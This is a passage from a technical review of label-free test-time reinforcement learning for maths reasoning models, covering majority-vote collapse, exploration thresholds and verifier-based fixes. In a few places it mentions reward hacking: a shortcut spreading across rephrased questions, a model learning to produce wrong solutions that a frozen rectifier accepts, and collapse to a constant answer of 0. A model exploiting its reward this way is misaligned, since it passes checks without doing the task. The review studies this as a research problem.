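These gains are hard to credit to the vote-based weighting because the baselines didn't use DPO. In the one direct test, on the same 3-billion-parameter model, replacing the variable β with a constant lowered accuracy from 45.8% to 42.0% on AMC and from 73.3% to 72.3% on MATH-500. The AMC difference of about three of 83 problems is surprisingly large given how little the formula changes the updates. Wang and colleagues did not repeat this test on MMLU-Pro, so DPO itself or the stored solutions may explain the improvement there.

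### Why a confident wrong majority passes both checks

Suppose that 26 of 32 rollouts agree on each of two questions, correctly on one and wrongly on the other. SCRL gives both majority answers a positive label and a reward of 0.81 before the entropy term. PC-Dr.DPO sets β to 1.625 for both. Any rule based on vote share alone gives the same result for both questions because their vote shares are equal.

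Both methods help mainly when a wrong majority is small. They reduce training on close votes, so strong wrong majorities make up a larger share of the total signal. SCRL may also penalise the correct answer, which gets a negative label if it has two of the 32 votes and its solutions have above-average entropy.

SCRL's entropy term adds information that the vote share lacks, but both measure the model's confidence. A familiar mistake, such as answering 100 to the price question, can produce both low entropy and a large majority. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a decisive wrong majority can look highly reliable.

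### Why clipping changes the speed but not the end point

With the common setting ε = 0.2, clipping stops rewarding further increases in a token's probability once it has risen by 20%. But the next round samples from the updated model, so the importance ratio returns to 1 and the probability can rise further.

If a question has single-token answers and the majority answer starts at 40%, the limit on update size allows that answer to reach about 48% after one round, then 58%, 69%, 83% and more than 99% after five. A smaller ε would require more rounds. The answer probabilities stop changing only where the average update is zero, and limiting the size of each update doesn't change where that happens.

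In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) make this argument for an idealised version of clipping. They add that clipping can change the outcome if another training term makes several end points possible, because a slower path may lead to a different one. Their equations assume very small steps, and with larger steps clipping may favour behaviour that is already common.

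### Why a KL penalty weakens as agreement grows

Unlike clipping, a KL penalty towards a fixed reference can change the end point of training. But Mroueh's formula shows that this penalty restrains the model less as agreement grows, because GRPO divides the rewards by the group's standard deviation. The GRPO objective that Chen and colleagues use, for example, applies this division only to the rewards and subtracts the KL penalty separately.

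The penalty's effective weight relative to the original rewards is therefore its nominal weight times the standard deviation. The table gives the effective weight for the nominal weight of 0.04 from *DeepSeekMath*.

| Share of votes for the majority answer | Standard deviation of rewards | Effective KL weight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.020 |
| 75% | 0.43 | 0.017 |
| 94% | 0.24 | 0.010 |
| 99% | 0.10 | 0.004 |

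The penalty has at most half its nominal strength, and it loses most of that as the group approaches unanimity. Hwang and Hwang credit Vojnovic and Yun with first deriving the effect for the KL penalty.

Subtracting the penalty from each rollout's reward before GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation would preserve the balance between reward and penalty. But in a unanimous group, rewards would differ only by the penalty, and the division would make those differences as large as those in other groups.

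Hwang and Hwang also estimate how strong a penalty would need to be to prevent one answer from taking over. They compare the KL term with a term that pulls all answers towards equal probability, and find that TTRL's usual weight of 0.001 is more than 300 times too small. The comparison is rough because it ignores individual tokens and the reference model's existing preferences, but it is consistent with the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues saw at the same weight, and with the delay of only about 40 steps that He and colleagues got from a weight of 0.005.

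A strong enough KL penalty pulls the model back towards its original answers. If the wrong answer, 100, was already more common than 96 among those answers, the penalty restores its lead.

### Three regimes for exploration

Hwang and Hwang use "exploration" to mean any part of the reward or loss that keeps probability spread over several answers. They ask how strong exploration must be to stop one answer from taking nearly all the probability on a single question. They call that concentration "collapse", whether the answer is right or wrong. We call it a "takeover" here to distinguish it from constant-answer collapse.

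Their simplest model has n possible answers with probabilities p_1 to p_n. Each answer has a score z_i, called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The reward for an answer is the probability that another sample agrees with it, and exploration pulls every answer towards the equal share 1/n with strength c. The logits then change at the rate

dz_i/dt = p_i(p_i − S) + c(1/n − p_i)

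where S is the sum of the squared probabilities. The first term favours answers that are already common, and the second favours rare ones. Hwang and Hwang prove that this produces three regimes:

- **c below 1/n.** One answer takes over, almost always the one that started with the highest probability.
- **c between 1/n and n/(4(n − 1)).** Either a takeover or an even spread can persist, depending on the starting probabilities.
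- **c above n/(4(n − 1)).** All answers end up equally likely.

For ten answers, the boundaries are 0.10 and 0.28. The even spread is not useful in itself, because a model that gives ten answers equally often is right 10% of the time.

In the middle regime, early intervention needs less exploration. If one answer leads with share M, below one half, and the other answers are equally likely, preventing a takeover requires

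c > n/(n − 1) · M(1 − M)

With ten answers, the required strength is 0.14 for a leading share of 15%, 0.23 for 30% and 0.27 for 40%.

The boundaries depend heavily on the reward, so a strength that works for one kind of agreement reward may be far too weak for another. For TTRL's majority reward with ten answers and groups of 16, Hwang and Hwang calculated boundaries of 0.36 and 0.77 by summing over every possible vote count. These figures cover only cases with one leading answer and equally likely rivals.

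### How large a bonus for rare answers must be

A pull towards equal probabilities is awkward when a question has no fixed list of answers, as in most mathematics problems. Hwang and Hwang therefore also studied a bonus for answers that are rare within the group. If N of G rollouts give an answer, each of them earns

c · (−log(N/G))

in addition to the majority reward, where log is the natural logarithm.

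The required coefficient follows from the last stage of a takeover, when seven of eight rollouts agree and one doesn't. Each of the seven earns 1 + c · log(8/7), and the dissenter earns c · log 8. The dissenter scores higher if

c · log 7 > 1

which means c > 0.514. For a group of G, the threshold is 1/log(G − 1). It falls as groups get larger, because a lone dissenter is rarer in a larger group and earns a larger bonus.

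This assumes that the program adds the bonus to the reward before GRPO's division, so the division scales both equally. If it adds the bonus afterwards, the division has already enlarged the dissenter's penalty to −√7, or −2.65. The bonus is worth only about 1.70c to the dissenter relative to the group average, so c must exceed 1.55 to reverse the push. Preventing a takeover from the start requires a somewhat smaller c than reversing one that is nearly complete.

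| Group size | Bonus before the division | Bonus after the division, to prevent a takeover | Bonus after the division, to reverse one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.514 | 1.375 | 1.554 |
| 16 | 0.369 | 0.938 | 1.526 |
| 32 | 0.291 | 0.705 | 1.674 |
| 64 | 0.241 | 0.565 | 1.946 |

The third column is for questions with unlimited possible answers; with ten, the thresholds are slightly higher. The coefficient needed to prevent a takeover is about two to three times larger if the bonus comes after the division. A developer who copies a coefficient from one training program to another could therefore lose the protection without noticing.

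A bonus can also be too large. If the number of possible answers is unlimited and the bonus is added before the division, a coefficient above 1/log 2 (about 1.44) makes even two agreeing rollouts score lower than rollouts with unique answers. Training then spreads the model over as many different answers as possible.

Even a well-chosen coefficient does not specifically protect the correct answer. In the original price group, adding the bonus before the division with c = 0.6 changes the advantage of 100 from +1.29 to +1.08 and that of each stray from −0.77 to −0.08. The correct answer's advantage falls from −0.77 to −1.50. The correct answer receives no majority reward, and its bonus is smaller than a stray's because two rollouts gave it.

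### The MATH-500 test

Hwang and Hwang first checked the thresholds in a simple setting, training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to answer 64 multiple-choice questions with a single letter. They used groups of 8, 16, 32 and 64, with two runs for each configuration. For both placements of the bonus, one answer took over in every run at 0.8 times the predicted threshold for preventing this, and in no run at about 1.2 times the threshold.

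They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on full written solutions to 128 MATH-500 problems, using the answer key to choose problems so that the majority answer was initially wrong on about half of them. Training lasted 200 steps without a KL penalty, and each step used 16 problems with eight rollouts each. The table gives averages over five or six runs, except for the coefficient of 1.45, which had three runs. Takeover means that one answer has at least 95% of the samples. It is counted only for problems that were not already close to this level at the start and that still produced readable answers.

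| Training | Problems with a takeover | pass@1 | maj@32 | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.354 | 0.537 | 0.816 |
| Majority reward only | 73% | 0.481 | 0.504 | 0.561 |
| Bonus of 0.6 before the division | 1% | 0.365 | 0.518 | 0.710 |
| Bonus of 0.6 after the division | 72% | 0.487 | 0.500 | 0.572 |
| Bonus of 1.45 after the division | 13% | 0.404 | 0.479 | 0.708 |

A bonus with a coefficient of 0.6 prevented takeovers when applied before the division but had almost no effect when applied after it. In further runs, the threshold was between 0.45 and 0.6 for a bonus applied before the division and between 1.2 and 1.8 for one applied after it, consistent with the predictions.

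Before the division, pass@32 was 0.710 with the bonus and 0.561 without it, so the samples included a correct answer on many more problems. But pass@1 was lower with the bonus, at 0.365 compared with 0.481. The majority reward alone raises pass@1 by making the model give its majority answer nearly every time. The bonus prevents this, so a user would have to take a majority vote to get comparable accuracy. Majority answers were about equally accurate, at 0.518 with the bonus and 0.504 without it.

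The surviving correct answers are useful only to someone who can identify them. Hwang and Hwang used a separate model, trained to score the steps of a solution, to choose the best of 32 samples. The chosen answers had an accuracy of 0.569 after training with the bonus, 0.526 after training without it, and 0.603 with the untrained model. On these problems, therefore, training with or without the bonus improved only the model's single answers. When the scoring model chose the answer, the bonus recovered a little over half of the accuracy lost by training without it.

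These results are from one small model on problems selected to be hard for voting. A higher coefficient was also risky. Of the three runs with a bonus of 0.8 before the division, one stopped producing readable answers, and the other two averaged a pass@1 of 0.243.

### Why exploration cannot correct a wrong majority

Hwang and Hwang prove that exploration cannot change how the answers rank by probability if it treats them all alike. Suppose 100 starts with a higher probability than 96. To overtake it, 96 would first have to reach the same probability. The training rule would then treat the two identically, so their probabilities would stay equal from then on. The same argument run backwards in time shows that they would also have been equal at the start, which they were not, so 96 can never catch up. Exploration can still keep 96 among the samples and bring its probability closer to that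 of 100.

The theorem covers the agreement and majority rewards when combined with an equalising pull, an entropy bonus or the bonus for rare answers. On Hwang and Hwang's reading, TTRL-Guard also treats all answers alike, so it could delay one answer from taking over but not change which one does. A rule that uses the content of the solutions could reorder the answers, but it would not be guaranteed to favour the correct one.

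The theorem describes the average update for a single question whose answer probabilities don't depend on training on other questions. In real training, random sampling can reverse a close vote, and all questions share the same parameters. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out corrections like those Wilson and colleagues observed, which can come from learning on other questions.

With the bonus, the majority answer in the MATH-500 test changed from wrong to right on 14.7% of the problems where it had started wrong, compared with 9.9% without the bonus. Among problems that started with a correct majority, 16.6% lost it with the bonus and 14.7% without. Neither difference was statistically significant, so there is little sign that the bonus helped the model find right answers.

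Shared parameters can also make the problem worse. In the multiple-choice test with the simpler agreement reward and too little exploration, ten runs that started with widely spread answers ended in a takeover. In nine of them, the same letter became the most likely answer to all 64 questions, and in the tenth, to 92% of them. The starting model probably made this constant-answer collapse easier, because 70% of the questions already had the same most likely letter.

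### Bonuses for novelty and entropy

*Evolving Language Models without Labels* (Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces EVOL-RL, which also combines the vote with a reward for variety. The paper reports higher pass@1 with EVOL-RL than with TTRL, whereas the bonus for rare answers lowered pass@1 in the test by Hwang and Hwang. At least two differences could explain the conflicting results.

First, the two methods reward different things. EVOL-RL adjusts credit for novelty only between rollouts on the same side of the vote, so a rollout can earn more by reaching the majority answer in an unusual way but gains nothing by abandoning that answer. The bonus for rare answers instead rewards a different final answer, so a model that always gives its majority answer scores lower. EVOL-RL can encourage varied reasoning without losing the increase in pass@1 that comes from settling on the majority answer.

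For the same reason, EVOL-RL should protect a correct minority answer less. A response that disagrees with the majority always scores below one that agrees, however novel its reasoning, so the novelty term does not stop a wrong majority from growing. Any correction would have to come from better reasoning learned on other questions.

The choice of problems probably matters too. Hwang and Hwang point out that methods with reported pass@1 gains were tested in settings where TTRL itself improves accuracy. TTRL did not improve the accuracy of the majority answers on their own 128 problems. More varied reasoning is likely to help most when the majority is usually right. They did not run EVOL-RL on their problems, so it is unknown which of the two explanations matters more.

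*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* uses a bonus that falls between these designs. It rewards rare answers, but by less when the model was uncertain while writing them. The bonus is added before GRPO's division, where a small coefficient has more effect. Because it depends on uncertainty as well as vote counts, it does not treat all answers alike and could in principle change their order. Whether that helps depends on whether the model is more confident in correct minority answers than in wrong ones.

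A plain entropy bonus, which rewards uncertainty in the model's output, has regimes similar to those for the equalising pull. With the majority reward, ten answers and groups of 16, the boundaries are 0.36 and 0.55. But GRPO programs often add the entropy term to the loss outside the division, so its effective strength falls as the group approaches agreement, as the KL penalty's does. Raising the sampling temperature has an even weaker effect. In Hwang and Hwang's equations, it changes only the speed of a takeover. This fits He and colleagues' finding that a higher temperature delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

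## Experiments that change who votes or check the winning answer

A reward can correct a wrong majority only if it uses information that the vote counts don't contain. This information can come from the text of the model's own solutions, from other models, or from a program that checks the answer. The source matters most on questions where the model is confidently wrong, because a signal that favors the same wrong answer can't correct it.

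### Scoring the steps that lead to an answer

CoVo, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose in place of majority voting, rewards solutions whose steps lead steadily to their own final answer. The program collects the different final answers in a group and cuts each solution into steps. At each step, it measures how probable the model finds each answer given the text so far. The distance from a partial solution s to an answer y is

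d(s, y) = −(1/|y|) · Σ log π(y_j | s, y_1 … y_(j−1))

where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer and π is the model's probability for each token. The program then calculates two scores:

- **Consistency** is the share of steps at which the solution's own answer is the closest.
- **Volatility** is the position of the last step at which another answer was closer, as a fraction of the solution.

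If another answer is closer than the solution's own final answer at two of ten steps, the later being the fourth, consistency is 0.8 and volatility is 0.4. On MATH-500, volatility averaged 0.27 for correct solutions and 0.82 for wrong ones. These averages mix easy and hard questions, but the reward depends on comparing rival answers to the same question, where the gap may be smaller.

All solutions with the same final answer get the same reward. The program represents each solution as a vector whose length is the solution's consistency and whose angle, in radians, is its volatility. The reward is the length of the group's average vector, so a small group of solutions can score higher than a large one.

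Volatility has little effect on this reward. If all the solutions in a group have the same volatility, their arrows point the same way and the reward is their average consistency. Even if half have a volatility of 0 and half a volatility of 1, the reward falls by at most 12%. CoVo therefore mainly rewards consistency, with a smaller "curiosity" term for improbable steps.

CoVo can help when the solutions that produce a wrong majority shift between answers before reaching the final one. It is less likely to help with the price question, because a solution that starts from the assumption that the two changes cancel will point to 100 from then on. It also can't correct a model that has started to answer 0 to everything, because with no other answer to compare against, every step counts as closest to 0.

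In tests on three models and seven sets of questions, CoVo scored an average of 0.5 points higher than TTRL. The largest differences, 2.5 points on AMC 2023, amount to one problem out of 40. Zhang and colleagues also found that reward accuracy was steadier with CoVo than with majority voting. But they trained for only one pass through the data, and TTRL scored almost as high, so their results are weak evidence that CoVo prevents a collapse. CoVo requires no extra solutions, but it adds about 4.5 seconds of computation per solution for a 7-billion-parameter model on one A100 processor.

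### A graph of agreeing solutions

Mehrish and Vascon (2026), in *CoRE*, replace the vote count with a graph in which the program links only solutions that share a final answer. The strength of the link between solutions i and j is

A_ij = (0.1 + 0.9 · s_ij) · √(w_i w_j)

where s_ij measures how similar their wording is and w_i is the model's relative confidence in solution i. The program gives every solution the same weight at first. It then repeatedly shifts weight towards solutions with strong links to others that already have a lot of weight, and the answer that ends up with the most weight becomes the pseudo-label.

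Because all solutions start with equal weight, the answer with the most votes has a head start. A correct group of n solutions overtakes a wrong group of m only if

c_correct > (m − 1)/(n − 1) · (w_wrong / w_correct) · c_wrong

where c is the average link strength from wording alone and w summarises the group's confidence. Suppose eight solutions are correct and 24 share a wrong answer. With equal confidence, the links between the correct solutions would have to be 3.3 times as strong. In the price example, with three votes for 100 and two for 96, they would have to be twice as strong.

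Wording alone can't produce such a difference. The similarity score s_ij is (1 + cosine)/2, and the cosine between two texts is never negative here because it compares weighted counts of character sequences. The wording part of a link is therefore between 0.55 and 1, so wording can make one group's links at most 1.8 times as strong as another's.

The rest has to come from confidence. Mehrish and Vascon observed a confidence gap that cuts the required ratio to about 29% of its original value, from 3.3 to just under 1. If the wrong solutions are the more confident ones, the required ratio rises. The same condition also allows a confident wrong minority to outvote a correct majority.

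Mehrish and Vascon trained seven models on several sets of questions, with three runs for each of the 42 combinations. Accuracy rose by an average of 20.4 points with the vote, 19.5 with the graph alone, 20.5 with confidence-weighted voting alone and 21.7 with the full method, CoRE. CoRE beat the vote in 27 combinations, tied in two and did worse in 13.

CoRE had its clearest advantage on the two hardest levels of MATH-500, where it beat the vote in 13 of 14 combinations, by 2.7 points on average. But when the seven models trained on all of MATH-500, CoRE did slightly worse than the vote for six of them. Its largest gain, 7.5 points, was on GPQA with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but confidence-weighted voting without the graph gained 15 points there.

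CoRE requires no extra solutions and very little extra computation. On three combinations of model and test, it reached TTRL's final accuracy in 54% to 70% fewer steps. This shows faster training but doesn't establish long-term stability. The training sets had at most 500 questions, and ordinary voting often remains stable at that size too.

### Labels from rephrased questions

*Co-rewarding* tests two other sources of labels. In one version, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, rewrites each question with a new setting but the same answer. The majority answer to the original question then becomes the label for the rewritten question, and vice versa. A model can't earn this reward just by giving consistent answers to one wording.

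This works best against mistakes that depend on wording. If the price question were rewritten to be about a town whose population grows by 20% and then falls by 20%, a model that thinks the changes cancel would answer 100 to both versions. A model that answers 0 to everything would also agree with itself.

Training with rephrased questions stayed stable on MATH, where performance declined under majority voting, but collapsed on the English part of DAPO. The paper suggests this happened because the rewritten DAPO questions were too similar to the originals. In ratings by another language model, rewriting increased sentence complexity by 9% for MATH but only 4% for DAPO. DAPO is also harder, which could equally explain the difference in stability.

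Part of the benefit comes from having more questions. When trained on MATH, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 79.8% on MATH-500 with ordinary voting on the original questions alone, 80.2% with ordinary voting on the original and rewritten questions, and 81.2% with exchanged labels. The method needs twice as many solutions for each original question, as well as a capable rewriter. Qwen3-32B rewrote nearly all of the MATH questions successfully, but Qwen3-1.7B succeeded on only 27%.

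### Labels from a slower copy of the model

The other version takes its votes from a teacher, a copy of the model that changes more slowly than the one being trained. Each training step moves the teacher's parameters a fraction of the way towards the current model's. This fraction starts at about 1% and shrinks during training. The teacher writes eight solutions to each question, and their majority answer becomes the label.

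The table gives results for Qwen3-4B-Base after training on DAPO. The figures for majority voting are from before its collapse, except in the third row.

| Training | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 26.2% | 21.1% |
| Majority voting, before collapse | 73.4% | 64.1% | 40.8% |
| Majority voting, after collapse | 2.8% | 4.9% | 1.4% |
| Rephrased questions | 73.8% | 75.9% | 43.8% |
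| Slow teacher | 77.8% | 91.9% | 48.5% |
| Slow teacher and rephrased questions | 79.2% | 90.5% | 49.0% |
| Gold reward | 83.6% | 85.1% | 52.9% |

The slow teacher stayed stable on every training set, and its labels grew steadily more accurate. With a teacher that never changed, label accuracy stayed around 25%. With ordinary voting, label accuracy rose briefly and then fell almost to zero.

An example from the majority-voting run shows why a slower teacher might help. The model correctly worked out that a question asked for 109 + 33, then gave 0 as its final answer. A teacher that had not yet learned this habit would vote for 142, so the 0 would earn no reward. Consistent with this, the collapse did little damage to tasks with a different answer format. Accuracy on CRUX, a code-understanding test, was 53.0% before the collapse and 52.8% after.

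The DAPO runs lasted 300 to 330 steps, about three passes through the data. Ordinary voting collapsed in that time, so the runs show that the slow teacher outlasted its baseline, but not that it would remain stable indefinitely. By the published schedule, about 23% of the teacher's parameter values still came from the original model after 300 steps. If a developer stretched the same schedule over 1,000 steps, less than 1% would, and the teacher would have much more opportunity to inherit flaws from the model being trained.

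This method requires generating a second set of eight solutions per question. It needs no additional model, because GRPO with a KL penalty already keeps a reference copy that can serve as the teacher.

### Whether several voters make independent mistakes

Another approach uses more than one voter. Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment (September 2025) trains on the majority answers from a debate between several agents. RLER (October 2025) combines rewards from an ensemble of models and measures self-bias, the tendency of a model's rewards to favour its own answers.

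How much this helps depends on whether the voters make the same mistakes. Suppose nine voters each answer 30% of questions wrongly, and each question has only two possible answers. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about 10% of questions. Now suppose instead that every voter gets the same 20% of questions wrong and makes independent mistakes on an eighth of the rest. Each voter is still wrong 30% of the time, but the majority is wrong on just over 20% of questions, and adding voters who share those errors can't reduce that below 20%.

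Copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. Debate between agents can expose a careless mistake, but it can also spread a persuasive wrong argument, making the agents' final votes less independent than their first answers. Using different models should help more, especially if they learned from different data. They may still share misconceptions, so the size of an ensemble is a poor measure of how many independent opinions it contains.

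Chen and colleagues argue that methods that compare several versions of a question, like the one with rephrased questions, usually delay reward hacking without eliminating it, because a shortcut can eventually spread to all the versions. The collapse on DAPO fits this view. They also warn that another language model acting as a judge can pass on its own biases.

Shen and colleagues asked a Qwen3 model to judge solutions before they gave it any special training. It accepted 52% of the wrong answers, so a second model's approval isn't necessarily strong evidence that an answer is correct.

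### Giving more votes to solutions that pass a code check

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* adds evidence from running code to the vote. For each solution, a language model writes a short Python program based on the reasoning, and the computer runs it. If the program's output matches the solution's final answer, that solution gets ω votes instead of one. The answer with the most votes becomes the pseudo-label as usual.

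A correct group of n solutions beats a wrong group of m if

n · (1 + (ω − 1)p) > m · (1 + (ω − 1)q)

where p and q are the shares of each group that pass the check. In the price example, if both solutions that answered 96 pass and none of the three that answered 100 do, any ω above 1.5 is enough. But with eight correct solutions and 24 that share a wrong answer, even a very large ω works only if the correct solutions pass more than three times as often.

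The check is best at catching arithmetic mistakes, because the computer executes the code correctly. It is less reliable when the reasoning sets up the problem wrongly, because a language model writes the program and may copy the error into it. For example, if a solution adds 20% to a price of 100 and then wrongly subtracts 20% of the original price, a program that does the same will output 100 and confirm the wrong answer.

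For five models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, average accuracy across AIME 2024, AMC and MATH-500 was 1.5 to 2.9 points higher than with TTRL. The paper's largest relative gain, 31.6%, was for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AIME 2024, where accuracy rose from 15.8% to 20.8%, an increase of one and a half problems out of 30. On MATH-500, the gains grew with difficulty, from 0.2 points on the easiest level to 2.0 on the hardest.

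Checking adds substantial computation because the program checks all 64 solutions to each question. Each solution can use up to 2,560 tokens and each check up to 1,024, so checking can add 40% to the maximum amount of generated text. The models trained for 10 episodes on MATH-500, 30 on AMC and 80 on AIME. These sets are small enough that TTRL itself ended well above the starting models, so the results show that checking improves the labels, but not that it prevents constant-answer collapse.

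### A checker trained on labelled questions

TRUER, the method of Shen and colleagues, uses a limited number of known answers to train a separate model, called a rectifier, to recognise wrong majorities. The rectifier reads a question and a solution, writes a short justification and gives a score from 0 to 9. During its own training, it earns

R = 1 − 2(p − c)²

where p is the score divided by 9 and c is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. There is a small penalty if the justification contradicts the score. Training gives extra weight to wrong majorities and correct minorities, where a vote would mislead.

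Shen and colleagues then freeze the rectifier and use it while training the main model on different questions:

1. The rectifier scores a solution that gives the most frequent answer. A score of 5 or more makes that answer the label.
2. If the rectifier rejects it, the program checks the second most frequent answer in the same way.
3. If neither passes, every solution gets 0 and the question contributes nothing to the update.

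Training the rectifier reduced the share of wrong answers it accepted from 52% to 18%. On one set of 92,160 responses from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, TRUER gave 73% fewer rewards to wrong solutions than majority voting did. It withheld rewards from about twice as many correct solutions, but still rewarded almost 98% as many correct solutions as majority voting did.

| Model and questions | Rectifier | Reward accuracy, TTRL | Reward accuracy, TRUER | pass@1, TTRL | pass@1, TRUER | pass@1, gold reward |
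|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 95.5% | 96.4% | 69.6% | 70.5% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AMC 2023 | Qwen3-1.7B | 74.8% | 86.1% | 56.1% | 57.1% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AMC 2023 | Qwen3-4B | 74.8% | 89.2% | 56.1% | 59.4% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2024 | Qwen3-1.7B | 61.4% | 86.8% | 20.2% | 21.5% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2024 | Qwen3-4B | 61.4% | 88.3% | 20.2% | 24.8% | 24.7% |

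TRUER had higher pass@1 than TTRL in all nine configurations that Shen and colleagues tested, including these five. The larger rectifier helped more, but it is unclear from this comparison whether that was because it was more capable or because its errors differed more from those of the model it checked.

The large increases in reward accuracy on AIME 2024 overstate the improvement. If a model is right 20% of the time, giving every solution a reward of 0 produces a reward accuracy of 80%. A rectifier that often abstains can therefore score well on this measure even if the model learns very little from its rewards.

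TRUER's clearest benefit is protecting correct answers that only a minority of samples give. With TRUER, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave at least one correct answer in 32 samples on 30 of the 40 AMC questions, up from 20 with TTRL, even though the rectifier was trained only on MATH questions.

A developer has to collect labelled questions, train the rectifier and run it once or twice for each question at every update. For the MATH-500 experiments, Shen and colleagues set aside 130 questions to develop the rectifier. Training the main model directly on those 130 questions would be a natural comparison, since even eight labelled questions can improve Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B a lot.

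The audited runs lasted only 90 to 120 updates, much shorter than many of the runs in which majority voting collapsed. The largest training set among the nine configurations had 600 questions. A frozen rectifier can't drift along with the main model, which is a reason to expect better long-term stability. But the main model may eventually learn to produce wrong solutions that the rectifier accepts, as happened with the fixed reward models that Gao and colleagues studied.

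### Votes that propose an answer and proofs that decide

JURY-RL, from Chen and colleagues, uses the strictest check. The model's votes select one candidate answer, and a theorem-proving system tries to prove it correct in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. If the proof succeeds, solutions with that answer receive a reward of 1 and the others receive 0. The system attempts only one proof per group of solutions, which takes far less computation than trying to prove every different answer.

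A popular wrong answer therefore can't earn the main reward unless the system mistranslates the question into a formal statement, in which case Lean may accept a valid proof of the wrong claim. If the translations are faithful, this part of the reward should stay reliable however long training continues.

It is harder to decide what to do when the proof fails. The answer may be wrong, but the system may also have failed to translate the question or find a proof. Giving every solution 0 would be safe but would teach the model nothing. Chen and colleagues instead use a fallback called ResZero, which penalises the majority answer and favours the more popular of the remaining answers. Let α be the majority answer's share of the votes. For each dissenting solution i, let z_i be the share of the other dissenters that gave the same answer, and let z̄ be the average of z_i over all dissenters. The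 rewards are

dissenter: α(z_i − z̄) + cα²

supporter: −cα + cα²

where c sets the strength of the penalty. In the original price group, with c = 1, these rewards give an advantage of −1.27 to each solution that answered 100, +1.06 to each that answered 96 and +0.56 to each stray. The fallback helps the correct answer here because it came second in the vote. It also reinforces the strays, though less strongly.

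The fallback does harm when the majority is correct but the system can't prove it. Suppose that 15 of 16 solutions give the correct answer and the proof fails. The rewards then have only two values, so c cancels under GRPO. Each correct solution gets an advantage of −0.26 and the single wrong one gets +3.87, whereas a gold reward would give the same values with the signs reversed. The value of ResZero therefore depends heavily on how often the system fails to prove correct answers.

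ResZero also can't correct a wrong answer that all 16 solutions share. In that case, when the proof fails, every reward is 0 and there is no update, even though Chen and colleagues describe ResZero as applying the most pressure when the model is most confidently wrong. JURY-RL would have to stop a wrong answer from spreading before the vote became unanimous.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on three models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. They report more stable training than with other label-free rewards, and pass@1 comparable to training with a gold reward. Pass@k was higher than with the gold reward, so the models kept more varied ways of reaching correct answers. The main practical limit is that the method only suits subjects where the system can state each question formally and prove its answer often enough to provide useful rewards.

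### Letting a model check its own answers on Countdown

A model can usefully check its own answers if checking is much easier than solving. He et al. tested this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. Finding a solution may require trying many combinations, but checking one takes only a short calculation.

When He and colleagues rewarded a model according to its own verification, reward accuracy dipped during training and then recovered. In their long DAPO runs with a consensus reward, reward accuracy fell and did not recover. This is probably because a consensus reward favors a wrong answer more as it becomes more common, whereas repeating a Countdown answer does not change whether its arithmetic is correct.

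The recovery is encouraging, but Countdown is an unusually favourable case. On the price question, checking the answer 100 requires the same understanding of percentages as finding the correct answer, 96, so a model that made the mistake while solving could easily repeat it while checking.
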